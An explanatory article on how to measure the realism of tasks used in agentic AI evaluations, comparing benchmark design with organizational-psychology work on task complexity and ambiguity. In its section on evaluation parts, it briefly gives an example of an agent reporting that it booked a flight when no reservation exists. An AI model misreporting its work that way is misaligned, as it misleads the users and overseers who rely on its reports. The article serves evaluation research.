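# How to measure the realism of tasks used to evaluate AI agents

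## What does it mean for an agent's test task to be realistic?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running programs, searching the web or sending messages. Developers and outside researchers find out what an agent can do by giving it a task and checking the result. A test in which an AI system uses tools over many steps in an environment to complete a task is called an agentic evaluation, and a collection of such tests with a common scoring method is called a benchmark. People who publish agent benchmarks often call the tasks realistic, usually meaning that someone does similar work for pay. The field has no accepted way to measure how similar the tasks are to that work, or in which respects, so these judgments rest mostly on impression.

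Realism is how closely a test task, including its instructions, environment and grading, resembles the work it stands for. The same task can therefore be realistic for one job and unrealistic for another.

A software company might give an agent a tidy task or a messy one. In the tidy task, a small repository (a folder of code with its history) contains a function that should export data to a file but fails. The repository includes tests, which are short programs that run the function and check its output, and the agent has to repair the function so that the tests pass. In the messy task, a customer writes that the monthly report is wrong, without saying which figure is wrong or what it should be. The documentation is out of date and there are no tests, but a colleague is available to answer questions. The report may be right and the customer may have misread it, in which case the best response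 is to explain this in a polite email and leave the code unchanged.

### The parts of an agentic evaluation

Most of the vocabulary comes from Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader is whatever scores the transcript or the outcome. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme for most of the tasks at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Those tasks consist of instructions, starting material such as code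 and data, and a scoring program. Four parts of a test are convenient to compare with real work: instructions, environment, tools and grading.

Designers of good tests try to give complete instructions. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, and that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Otherwise, a capable agent can fail through no fault of its own, for example when a task asks for a script without naming the folder it belongs in and the tests look in one particular folder. Messy tasks at work depend largely on information in people's heads, which tidy tasks hardly require. Kwa and colleagues call this information context, meaning what experienced employees use to do a task that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Someone who maintains a piece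 of software, for instance, remembers its earlier bugs and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch this week or a thorough fix next month.

Test environments tend to be static. Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their own tasks differ from real ones, including that little changes unless the agent changes it, no other agents take part, few tasks limit resources in a way that matters, and few penalize a single mistake. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, describes benchmarks that are less static. In one of them, OSWorld 2.0, new budget limits arrive through a team chat while the agent is working on a purchase order. The survey also offers two useful dimensions for describing environments, openness and persistence. Openness is how much the agent must discover for itself about the relevant files, rules and people.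 Persistence is whether the job ends when the agent delivers something, or stays open until others approve it or later events disturb it. The survey's main example, which resembles the messy task, is an agent that must keep a business report current until someone approves it, while the figures change in a workbook not mentioned in the request.

An agent's score partly measures its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Tests usually give the agent a few tools and permission to use them. For example, an agent can solve every task in HCAST, the largest of the task sets that Kwa and colleagues used, by editing text through a command line. At work, access is often part of the problem. Xu and colleagues describe a banking task in which the agent, asked to unlock a customer's card, has to look up the policy, notice a security hold and pass the matter to the security team. In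 the messy task, the most useful tool is probably the colleague. Leaving the colleague out of the test changes the job, and simulating one who gives prompt, correct answers arguably changes it too, though less.

The gap between a test and real work is easiest to overlook in grading. A program, another language model or a person can grade an attempt. Programs are cheap and consistent, but Kwa and colleagues point out that automatic scoring constrains the form of a solution and leaves less room for open-ended work and for judgment about what is worth doing. It also sometimes gives the wrong grade. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, failed the test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A human reviewer might have welcomed that solution, or might have worried about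 its effect on the airline. Kwa and colleagues had the maintainers of METR's own code grade attempts at a handful of real issues as they would a co-worker's. A fix got no marks if it needed fundamental rework, a quarter of the marks if it needed smaller changes before they could accept it, three quarters if they had only quibbles, and full marks if they could accept it as it stood.

A task can be realistic in one part and artificial in another. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its bug reports and code from real projects but grades solutions by running tests. Xu and colleagues sort benchmarks by where the tasks come from and describe a tradeoff between control and realism. Experts who write questions from scratch can specify the requirements exactly. Tasks drawn from real requests have authentic content, and tasks set in working websites or phone apps let the agent's actions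 have effects. Tasks modeled on a whole professional workspace reproduce the most of an actual assignment, and usually cost the most to build and check. That ordering seems right, but it ranks methods of construction, and two tasks built by the same method can still differ greatly in realism.

### Realism and its neighbors

People confuse four other properties with realism. The table defines each one and gives a change to the export repair that would alter that property but not the others.

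| Property | What it describes | A change that moves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | How closely one task resembles the work it stands for | Replace an invented repository with a company's real one, of the same size and with the same fault and tests |
| Representativeness | How well a whole set of tasks matches the mix of tasks in a job or an economy | Keep this task and replace the other ninety-nine in the set |
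| Task complexity | How many acts, pieces of information and dependencies a task contains, and how they change, whoever performs it | Spread the fault over five files that depend on one another |
| Ambiguity | Lack of clarity about what the requester wants, how to do it, or how someone will judge the result | Start from a real request that leaves the date format open, instead of a real request that states it |
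| Task difficulty | How often a given person or AI system fails at the task | Give the identical task to a weaker agent |

Changing a task's complexity or ambiguity leaves its difficulty unchanged only for an agent good enough to succeed every time at both versions. For most agents, the version that looks harder will also be harder, which is one reason people confuse complexity, ambiguity and difficulty.

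METR uses "messiness" to mean features that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks, such as unclear success criteria or irreversible mistakes. Adding these features makes a test more realistic only if the work it represents has them. Some companies, for example, write precise bug reports and keep thorough tests. A tidy task represents that work accurately, and a vaguer version would be less realistic.

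Realistic tasks can also be unrepresentative of the job they come from. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, treat realism and representativeness as separate requirements: each task should have the context, tools, output and constraints of the real one, and the tasks together should occur in realistic proportions. They note that discretionary decisions take up only a small fraction of a public servant's time, compared with administration and coordination. A benchmark of a hundred faithfully copied decisions would therefore give a false picture of the job, even though each task was realistic. The gaps are wider across a whole economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) added two robotics datasets to its collection of agent benchmarks to improve the coverage of physical work, but the coverage remained limited.

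Unlike the rest, difficulty depends partly on who does the task. On one of the METR issues that Kwa and colleagues used, a maintainer produced an acceptable fix in 20 minutes. An outside contractor, skilled but new to the project, spent 113 minutes on the same issue and got a quarter of the marks. Difficulty also isn't a reliable guide to how long a responsibility lasts. Xu and colleagues observe that a hard question may be over once someone answers it, while an easy form can stay open for weeks awaiting a signature.

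In ordinary usage, a single phrase covers all of these distinctions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes many standard benchmarks for using artificial or tightly constrained tasks, quite unlike professional work, which it calls "messy, context-dependent, and often ambiguous". The criticism is fair, but it contains several claims, and a benchmark could address one without addressing the others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, had its reviewers record whether each task was one for which a person would really use a model. The question is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish the export repair from the customer's complaint, since the answer would be yes for both.

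Suppose an agent succeeds at the tidy task and fails at the messy one. The messy task is more ambiguous, probably more complex, and has fewer of the tests that would have helped the agent notice its mistakes. We can't tell from the two results alone which of these differences caused the failure, or whether realism itself contributed.

### Time horizon, reliability and validity

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the agent's results, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone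 for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

Any measure of an agent's ability or a task's realism has to meet two standards that psychologists developed for tests of people. A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result when someone repeats it or a different person applies it. It is valid if the result means what people take it to mean. The tests in the tidy task should give the same result for the same repair every time, so they are reliable. But repeating them can't show whether an agent that passes can do a programmer's job, which is a question of validity. The messy task is more likely to have a problem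 with reliability. Its graders look at something close to the work, but two experienced people may disagree about whether the agent handled the customer well.

Engineers also call an agent reliable when it succeeds consistently. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in three out of three. This kind of reliability is a property of the agent, so a perfectly reliable measure can show that an agent is erratic.

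*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes two kinds of evidence for validity from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. One is a reasoned argument that the chosen tasks and the definition of an error fit the ability being measured. The other is agreement between tests. If two groups independently build benchmarks for the same ability, systems that do well on one should do well on the other. A realism rating would be reliable if different raters gave the customer's complaint similar scores. Showing that the rating is valid would also require some evidence that scores correlate with something outside the rating, such as how closely test results match performance on the job.

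### Why anyone wants a measure

People use benchmark scores to forecast when AI will automate work. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They projected that, if the trend holds for real tasks, an agent will be able to do a month of human software work sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Others use these figures in their own forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within two months, Cotra found that guess much too conservative, because a new model's horizon was estimated at roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66.

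The other use is to judge risk. Many developers of the most advanced models have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Errors in either direction matter here. An agent may look more capable than it is if the tests are tidier than the real world, or safer than it is if the tests are faulty. Anthropic warns that when a strong model never passes a task in many trials, the task is usually broken.

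Both uses assume that test scores carry over to the work. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the gap between benchmarks and deployment as "of an unknown size". The assumption has become harder to avoid as agents improve. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the central question is how far progress on tasks that a program can check extends to work where success is harder to measure.

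In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing about mass automation from the chart. Contrived tasks are one reason, but Witkin puts more weight on how METR timed human experts. It used about three people per task, mostly from its staff's professional contacts, and paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed. Contrived tasks alone would not justify Witkin's conclusion, since an artificial test can still rank agents correctly or track their progress. Witkin also treats the messiest half of METR's tasks as the most realistic and proposes that their results should have been the headline, which is also a judgment about realism made without a measure of it. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors describes trading realism off against the variety of tasks and the cost of building and running them. Test builders can calculate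 that cost, but nobody can yet measure how much realism the spending adds.

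## How have organizational psychologists defined task complexity?

Comparing a test task with real work requires describing both in the same terms. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They gave people tasks in laboratories to learn about behavior in general, but the results depended heavily on which tasks they chose. *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research* (Hackman, 1968), a report for the US Air Force, mentions an experiment in which differences among three types of task accounted for up to half the variation in some features of what groups produced. Yet researchers had no good method for describing how tasks differed, and mostly relied on looking at them.

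Organizational psychologists also worried that laboratory tasks were unlike real ones. Mennecke and Wheeler, in *An Essay and Resource Guide for Dyadic and Group Task Selection*, quote a description of laboratory tasks as "neatly packaged and small in scope", which would also fit many agent benchmarks. Complexity became one of the main candidates for describing the difference because a researcher can, in principle, determine it from the task before anyone attempts it.

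### Four ways to describe a task

Hackman defines a task as material to work on and instructions about it. The instructions may state a goal, the operations to perform, or both. By this definition, asking someone to think about a picture and explain it is a task, but "Think!" is not, because it gives the person nothing to think about. In the tidy task, the material is the repository and the goal is to make the tests pass. The messy task has plenty of material, but its only instruction is a complaint, so the worker has to infer the goal.

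Researchers could describe a task by any of the following:

- Its own features, such as the size of the repository or the clarity of the instructions. Hackman calls this "task qua task".
- The behavior it requires, meaning what someone has to do to succeed. For the tidy task this includes finding the fault and changing the code.
- The behavior people actually show when they do it, which was the usual way to describe jobs. Some programmers might read the whole function, and others might try a change and see what happens.
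- The abilities it calls on, such as reasoning or knowledge of a programming language.

Hackman wanted to explain how tasks affect behavior, so he rejected describing tasks by how people actually behave when doing them, which would make the explanation circular. If a task counts as demanding because people struggle with it, its demands can't explain why they struggle. He thought describing tasks by the abilities they require had a slightly milder form of the same problem. Critics of describing a task's own features objected that the list of features is almost endless and that nobody knew which ones influenced behavior. Hackman took this objection seriously but thought nobody had yet shown the approach to be impractical.

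Describing a task by the behavior it requires looked most promising, because that behavior depends on the task and not on the performer, but it was unclear how detailed the description should be. Hackman repeats a military example in which the task is to run a mile in ten minutes on a smooth concrete road, on a windless, sunny day at 70°F, wearing normal boots and carrying a 30-pound load. The psychologist who devised the example warned that describing every task this way would fill huge volumes.

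These descriptions leave out how a task appears to the person doing it. Some researchers held that the task is whatever the performer takes it to be, and others distinguished the official task from the performer's private one. Hackman accepted that people redefine tasks, sometimes drastically, but treated this as an early stage of doing the task. If redefinition were part of the task itself, a researcher would have to know each performer's needs and goals before describing the task. On Hackman's view, a programmer who reads the customer's complaint as a request to rewrite the reporting code has received the same task as everyone else and changed it.

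### Wood's three kinds of complexity

Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, proposed a general model in which every task has products, required acts and information cues. A product is a measurable result, such as a working export function. Required acts are the purposeful behaviors needed to create the product, whoever performs them. Information cues are facts about the material that the performer can use to make a judgment, such as an error message. Mennecke and Wheeler, who summarize the model at length, say that Wood combined two of the ways of describing tasks that Hackman had reviewed, one based on the behavior a task requires and the other on the task's own features.

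Wood derives three kinds of complexity from these parts. Component complexity depends on the number of distinct acts and cues. Coordinative complexity comes from the relationships among acts, cues and products, including the order and timing of the acts. Dynamic complexity comes from changes in those relationships. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) explains that a change in the world during the task forces the performer to monitor events and adapt.

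Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, give a recent version of the calculation. For component complexity, Figliè and colleagues count the distinct cues that each act requires and add them up over all the acts:

TC₁ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here cᵢ is the number of cues for act i, and n is the number of acts. For coordinative complexity, TC₂, they count dependencies, meaning cases where one act needs something from another. They combine the two with weights of 1 and 2, which they take from Wood:

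TC = TC₁ + 2 × TC₂

The tidy task might break down into five acts.

| Act | Cues | Number of cues | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | The error message; where the error occurred | 2 | Nothing |
| Open the export function | The function's name | 1 | Running the tests |
| Find the fault | The code; the output it produces; the output the test expects | 3 | Opening the function |
| Change the code | The faulty line | 1 | Finding the fault |
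| Run the tests again | Whether the failing test now passes; whether the others still pass | 2 | Changing the code |

Component complexity is 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 9. There are four dependencies, so the total is 9 + 2 × 4 = 17.

Figliè and colleagues asked 134 industrial decision-makers to answer questions about a factory using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. The simplest question, which asked for the day in May when the factory's consumption was highest, scored 3 for complexity. Choosing the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and the next best, scored 9. The hardest task, which scored 31, was to assign a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines without choosing two from the same family.

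In a pilot, the median times for these tasks were 91, 184 and 357 seconds, and in the main study participants reported more mental workload on tasks with higher scores. This is some evidence that the score measures something real, but any sensible measure would have ranked these three tasks in the same order, and a tenfold increase in the score went with only a fourfold increase in time. The weights are also hard to justify except as a convenience, because Mennecke and Wheeler report that Wood's three kinds of complexity interact, so no simple weighted sum can give the total precisely.

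The same task can get different totals depending on how finely a rater divides it. Splitting "find the fault" into reading the code and comparing the outputs leaves the number of cues at nine but adds a dependency, which raises the total from 17 to 19. What the rater counts as one cue can matter more. If the repository has twelve other tests and the rater counts each result as a separate cue, component complexity rises from 9 to 20.

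Repeated cues cause a similar problem. The power-down question in the factory study has only four distinct cues, but its component score is 7 because cues needed for both acts are counted once for each act. A rule that counted each cue once for the whole task would give 4. In Wood's model, overlapping demands make a task less complex, but a rater still has to decide how much to subtract.

Counting dependencies also leaves out part of what Wood meant by coordination. Mennecke and Wheeler explain that coordinative complexity also depends on the number of turning points in the relationship between a task's inputs and outputs. For instance, adding detail to a customer reply helps up to a point, then makes the reply harder to follow.

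Figliè and colleagues set dynamic complexity to zero by freezing the factory's data, and it is zero in the tidy task too, because nothing changes unless the agent changes it. One way to score it, in keeping with Wood's definition, is to calculate the other two scores for each period of the work and add up the changes:

TC₃ = Σ (|change in TC₁| + |change in TC₂|)

If the company switched to a new file format halfway through the export repair, raising component complexity from 9 to 11 and coordinative complexity from 4 to 5, the dynamic score would be 3. The score would be the same if the company had announced the switch a month earlier, even though a worker can plan for an announced change.

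### Where counting breaks down

Counting the required acts works for the tidy task because someone has already decided what the product is. In the messy task, the worker has to find out what the product is, and the required acts depend on what they find.

If the report is right and the customer misread it, the worker needs one cue to learn which figure looks wrong and two to check that figure against the source data. Explaining the misreading in an email takes two more cues: what the figure means and what the customer thought it meant. With two dependencies, the total is 5 + 2 × 2 = 9, about half the score of the tidy task.

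If the report is wrong, the worker asks the same question and establishes the correct value from the documentation, the colleague and the source data. The worker then finds the fault, repairs it, checks the new report and writes to the customer. If these six acts use 1, 3, 3, 1, 2 and 2 cues and there are five dependencies, the total is 12 + 2 × 5 = 22.

The messy task therefore scores 9 or 22, depending on a fact that the worker doesn't know at the start. Neither score includes the difficulty of not knowing which list of acts applies. The cues are hard to count as well. Out-of-date documentation might count as a cue, a misleading cue or no cue, and a ten-minute conversation with the colleague might be one cue or twenty. A rater could get a definite number by waiting until someone has finished and counting what they did, but that number would describe actual behavior and so have the circularity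 that Hackman objected to.

Figliè and colleagues avoided much of this problem by constraining their tasks. The instructions for the hardest task list the indicators to check for each crew, such as alarm time and idle time for maintenance. Without that list, participants would have had to decide which data mattered, and the researchers would have struggled to settle on a count of sixteen cues. Even so, the two harder tasks had no single correct answer. The researchers used the simplest scoring rules they could defend and acknowledge that other solutions may have been reasonable. The complexity score does not reflect this ambiguity, because a task with sixteen cues and one undisputed answer would have received the same score.

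Mennecke and Wheeler tried to make a laboratory task more like real group work. Students play five roles in a discussion of a business school's policies, and each player holds only some of about 75 facts. Mennecke and Wheeler believe the task is more complex and more realistic because it doesn't state outright which problems the group must address.

They rate the task high on all three of Wood's scales, but the dynamic rating is questionable. They justify it by saying that the group's focus shifts as members share information. But the facts in the case stay the same, and only the group's understanding changes. If learning something new were enough to make a task dynamic, many tasks would qualify, including the tidy one.

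### Campbell's sources of complexity

In 1988 Donald J. Campbell identified four qualities that make a task complex. *The relationship between internet user type and user performance* (2015) lists them as several possible paths to the desired result, several desired results, conflict among these, and uncertain links between actions and results.

The messy task has all four. The worker can start with the customer, the colleague or the data. The customer wants a correct report and presumably a quick reply, and these conflict because a thorough check takes time. The links are uncertain because the colleague may not know the reason for the figure.

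Campbell uses combinations of these qualities to define types of task. A simple task has none of them. A problem task has several paths to a single result, and a decision task has several desired results. A judgment task has conflict or uncertainty but only one path and one result. A fuzzy task has several paths and several desired results. The messy task is a fuzzy task, and the tidy task is a problem task because a programmer can repair the function in many ways but has one set of tests to pass.

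This typology covers the problems a rater has when counting acts and cues, but it is coarse, since the customer's complaint and starting a company both count as fuzzy tasks. The number of paths is also an unreliable sign of complexity, since a repair is easier when ten different changes would work than when only one would. Complexity probably depends on how many of the plausible paths fail and how soon the worker can tell.

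Complexity in this sense also differs from vagueness. The 2015 article on web searches notes that some searches are complex because they take a lot of effort, but lack some of the usual features of open-ended, poorly defined searches.

### Longer lists and networks

Many later researchers added to the list of things that make a task complex. According to Figliè and colleagues, a 2012 review by Liu and Li found three kinds of definition in earlier work. Structural definitions, like Wood's, concern the number and arrangement of a task's elements. Resource definitions concern what the task demands of the performer, such as attention or memory. Interaction definitions place complexity in the relationship between the task, the performer and the surroundings.

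Liu and Li's own framework has ten dimensions, including size, variety, ambiguity, novelty and time pressure. Ham's *Identification and Organization of Task Complexity Factors* (2013) lists 21 factors, using nuclear power plants as its main example. Long lists like these may help predict how difficult people will find a task. But if ambiguity counts as complexity, a long, clear task and a short, vague one could both score high.

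Nuclear engineering also provides some of the best evidence for objective scoring. TACOM, a measure developed for emergency procedures at power plants, combines five scores: the information operators must process, the logic connecting the steps, the number of actions, the knowledge of the system that operators need, and the difficulty of establishing criteria for a decision. According to *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, studies in full-scale simulators have found more human error on procedures with higher scores. TACOM probably works well largely because emergency procedures list their steps in writing, so raters start from the same acts. Tasks such as handling a customer's complaint have no such list.

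Haerem, Pentland and Miller (2015), in *Task Complexity*, instead treat a task as a network of acts and cues, each belonging to a particular actor, and measure complexity by the number of paths through the network. The tidy task has one path if the worker does the five acts in order. In the messy task, there might be three ways to learn which figure is in doubt, two ways to establish its correct value and two ways to finish, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths. One more choice between two options would double that to 24, but would add only a few points to Wood's score. Haerem and colleagues argue that complexity itself grows exponentially in this way.

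The network also includes the colleague and the customer as actors, either of whom may need to ask someone else. In Wood's model, which concerns individuals, an answer from the colleague is just another cue. *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020) applies a similar idea to a helper who remotely guides a worker through a physical job. Each remark or action is an event in the network and generates cues that make other events possible.

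Haerem and colleagues point out that one can draw the network for the ideal version of a task and for what people were observed doing, then compare the two. A later study, *The effect of repertoire, routinization and enacted complexity*, used software to find patterns in records of crisis management and invoice management. Its theory predicts performance from the complexity of what people did, the number of recognizable patterns in their actions, and the share of actions that fit those patterns. Transcripts of many trials could easily provide the same kind of record for AI agents.

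But a network drawn from transcripts would look more complex if the agent took unnecessary steps, even on an easy task. This is again the circularity Hackman warned about. An ideal network avoids that problem, but someone has to decide which options to include, and an open-ended task has no obvious limit on them.

### Does complexity depend on the person and the situation?

Beckmann and Goode (2017) argue in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* that researchers can't judge a task's complexity from its materials alone. They study computer simulations in which people change some variables and see how other variables respond. Participants usually explore the simulation to learn how it works, then try to bring certain outputs to target values. A relationship that matters for exploring may be irrelevant for reaching the targets, so the same simulation can have a different level of complexity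 in each phase. Complexity also depends on the situation, because the screen layout and the story around the simulation determine which cues people can see.

Beckmann and Goode therefore think that complexity depends on how many cues a person must process at the same time, and that total counts of variables or relationships are the wrong measure. A monthly report with fifty figures, each copied from its own source, has fifty relationships, but a worker can check them one by one. A single figure calculated from six sources that affect one another has fewer relationships but may still be harder to get right.

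Beckmann and Goode tested this on existing data from 294 university students who had tried to control four simulated systems. The most promising indicator of complexity was the largest number of influences on any one output. The total numbers of variables and relationships were poor indicators. These results may not extend to office work, because the study covered only four systems and their variables had no real-world meaning.

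Beckmann and Goode treat complexity as a property of the task and the situation, not of the person. They use "difficulty" for how a person experiences that complexity, and they treat performance scores as indicators of difficulty. The person still matters because people sometimes succeed without doing what the designer had in mind. Someone who knows the subject may treat several cues as one familiar pattern. Others correct each error as it appears and reach the targets without learning how the system works.

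Adding a familiar story to make a simulation seem more real can cause the same problem. Participants can then rely on what they already know about the subject, so their scores no longer measure how well they learn a new system. An agent that had already seen a repository during training might have a similar advantage on the tidy task. In such cases, the complexity the designer calculated is a poor measure of what the performer had to do.

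The best reply to the objection is an earlier argument by the psychologist Sells, whom Hackman quotes. Sells argued that anyone who wants to study how people and situations interact must measure the situation independently of people's perceptions of it. Figliè and colleagues make a similar case for interfaces, arguing that researchers who score a task's complexity in advance can separate the task's demands from those that a chatbot or dashboard adds.

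Evaluators of AI agents have a further reason to want a complexity measure that doesn't depend on who performs the task. New models appear every few months, and a score that depended on the performer could change with each release while the task stayed the same. Evaluators couldn't then use it to check whether agents had learned to handle more complex work.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Supporters of objective scoring can accept most of what Beckmann and Goode say about situations just by including the instructions, the environment and the tools in their description of the task. It is harder for them to account for people's freedom to choose their own method. Figliè and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between two similar pairs of headphones, who could read a detailed comparison or make the task trivial by flipping a coin.

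A designer can set a standard that the choice must meet, which rules out flipping a coin, and then count the acts needed to meet it. The tests are that standard for the export repair. Nobody has written a standard for the customer's complaint, and two managers might write different ones.

### One quantity or several?

Researchers still disagree about whether complexity is one quantity. A single number could help compare studies. Figliè and colleagues point out that reviews often sort tasks into "simple" and "complex", labels too broad to show whether the tasks in two studies were comparably demanding. Haerem and colleagues' count of paths gives one number without requiring researchers to choose weights for acts and dependencies.

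But adding up different kinds of complexity can hide important differences between tasks. Looking up seventeen unrelated facts in a spreadsheet would score 17, the same as the export repair, but the lookups don't depend on one another, so an early mistake wouldn't affect the rest. Mennecke and Wheeler predict, but don't test, that as a group grows, each member will have fewer acts and cues to deal with but more coordination. If they are right, the total could stay the same even though the work had changed. Separate scores are therefore safer for judging whether a test resembles a job.

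Researchers also disagree about which dimensions make up task complexity. Liu and Li's ten dimensions include ambiguity, which isn't among Wood's three kinds of complexity. The messy task may therefore be simpler than the tidy one by Wood's count, but it would be more complex if ambiguity were given enough weight.

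## How have ambiguity and uncertainty in work been defined and rated?

Wood's counts of acts and cues leave out ambiguity, so comparing a test with real work requires another way to describe ambiguity. Organizational researchers have mostly described it by asking workers how clear their work is.

Some definitions also separate ambiguity from uncertainty. In a 1986 article on how organizations use information, Daft and Lengel define uncertainty as missing information, where people know what to ask but lack the answer. Their term "equivocality", which is close to ambiguity, describes situations with several conflicting interpretations, where people may not know what to ask. In the tidy task, the worker is uncertain where the fault is. In the messy task, the worker also doesn't know whether the problem lies in the report or in the customer's reading of it.

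### Perrow's two dimensions

In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967), the sociologist Charles Perrow compares organizations as different as steel mills and psychiatric hospitals by their technology. By technology he means whatever people do to a raw material to change it, whether that material is metal, a document or a person.

Perrow describes this work by how often exceptions arise, meaning cases that the usual way of working doesn't cover, and by how analyzable those exceptions are. An exception is analyzable if people can work out a response by systematic reasoning, perhaps with the help of a manual, and unanalyzable if they have to rely on experience, intuition or guesswork. Combining these two dimensions gives four types of work, shown here with Perrow's industrial examples.

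| | Exceptions are analyzable | Exceptions are hard to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| Few exceptions | Routine: standard steel, screws and bolts | Craft: specialty glass |
| Many exceptions | Engineering: heavy machinery | Nonroutine: aerospace |

Analyzability is fairly easy to apply to a single task, but the frequency of exceptions is harder to apply because it describes a stream of cases. A rater could ask how unusual the task is in the job it represents, or how many surprises the worker meets while doing it, and the answers may differ. A support team might receive four complaints about wrong reports every week, so this messy task would be typical for that team, yet each complaint could still involve several surprises.

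### Questionnaires for Perrow's dimensions

Lynch made an early attempt to measure Perrow's idea by questionnaire in *A Framework for a Comparative Analysis of Library Work*, which compared 15 departments in three academic libraries. In all of them, Lynch found that events were predictable, operations were routine and the work required relatively little knowledge. This may be because the work really is similar, or because questions general enough to suit every department miss the difference between cataloguing a book and helping a reader find one. Raters of agent tasks would face the same problem if they used one set of questions for coding, research and customer service.

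Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) used a similar pair of dimensions, task difficulty and task variability, to explain how 120 work units in a government employment agency organized themselves. Their "difficulty" is closer to low analyzability than to how often people fail. Hage and Aiken, whose work Lynch discusses, reduced Perrow's scheme to a single dimension, how routine the work was overall. A single dimension can't distinguish a craft from engineering, because each is routine on only one of Perrow's two dimensions.

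Withey, Daft and Cooper (1983), in *Measures of Perrow's Work Unit Technology*, compared earlier researchers' questionnaires and built a new scale from their items. Five items concern exceptions, for example whether tasks are the same from day to day, whether people in the unit do the same job in the same way most of the time, and how repetitive their duties are. The other five concern analyzability, for example whether there is a clearly known way to do the main types of work, an understandable sequence of steps, and a body of knowledge to guide the worker. Very similar items appear in a textbook exercise, McGraw Hill's *Does your job require an organic or mechanistic structure?*, in which students can answer as though studying were their job.

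Withey and colleagues reported an internal consistency above 0.8 for both scales. Internal consistency is high when people who score high on one item of a scale also tend to score high on the others. If every item varies equally, the usual statistic is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Five items with an average correlation of 0.5 give 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. This is a respectable result, but a researcher can also reach it by asking nearly the same question five times. A high value doesn't show that two people would describe the same work in the same way.

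To test validity, Withey and colleagues examined whether different questionnaires agreed on how many exceptions work involves and how analyzable it is, and whether they distinguished these two dimensions. The dimensions are hard to separate in practice because work with many exceptions also tends to have few established procedures. The distinction still seems worth making for agent tasks, because an agent that can follow a manual might handle any number of analyzable exceptions and still fail at the first one that needs judgment.

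### Role ambiguity and the wording problem

Perrow's dimensions describe the work of a whole unit. Another line of research began with the role of a person in a job, defined as the expectations that other people have of them. Role ambiguity means that these expectations are unclear, and role conflict means that they are incompatible. *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (Rizzo, House and Lirtzman, 1970) introduced what became the standard questionnaire for measuring both.

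The questionnaire has 14 items, according to *Role Stress*, a summary by QIC-WD, a US center that studies the child welfare workforce. Six measure ambiguity, such as whether people know their responsibilities, and eight measure conflict, such as whether they receive incompatible requests. Rizzo and colleagues found that managers' answers formed two independent factors, meaning groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Scores tended to correlate in the expected directions with job satisfaction, anxiety and the wish to leave.

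The ambiguity items describe something good and the conflict items something bad, which is a problem. A short classroom version, McGraw Hill's *Measuring Role Conflict and Role Ambiguity*, has the same pattern. One ambiguity item is "I know exactly what is expected of me", and one conflict item is "I work on unnecessary things". Answers run from 1 to 7, and the scoring reverses the ambiguity items so that a high score means more ambiguity. Someone who agrees with every item by answering 6 therefore gets 6 for conflict but 2 for ambiguity.

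Habits like this could separate the two groups of items even if ambiguity and conflict were the same thing. Tracy and Johnson argued in 1981 that the scales might measure stress and comfort instead. This objection weakens the statistical evidence that the questionnaire measures ambiguity and conflict separately, but the two still differ in principle, since two managers can give a worker clear instructions that contradict each other. QIC-WD describes them as distinct but moderately related, which is more plausible than complete independence because a badly run workplace is likely to produce both.

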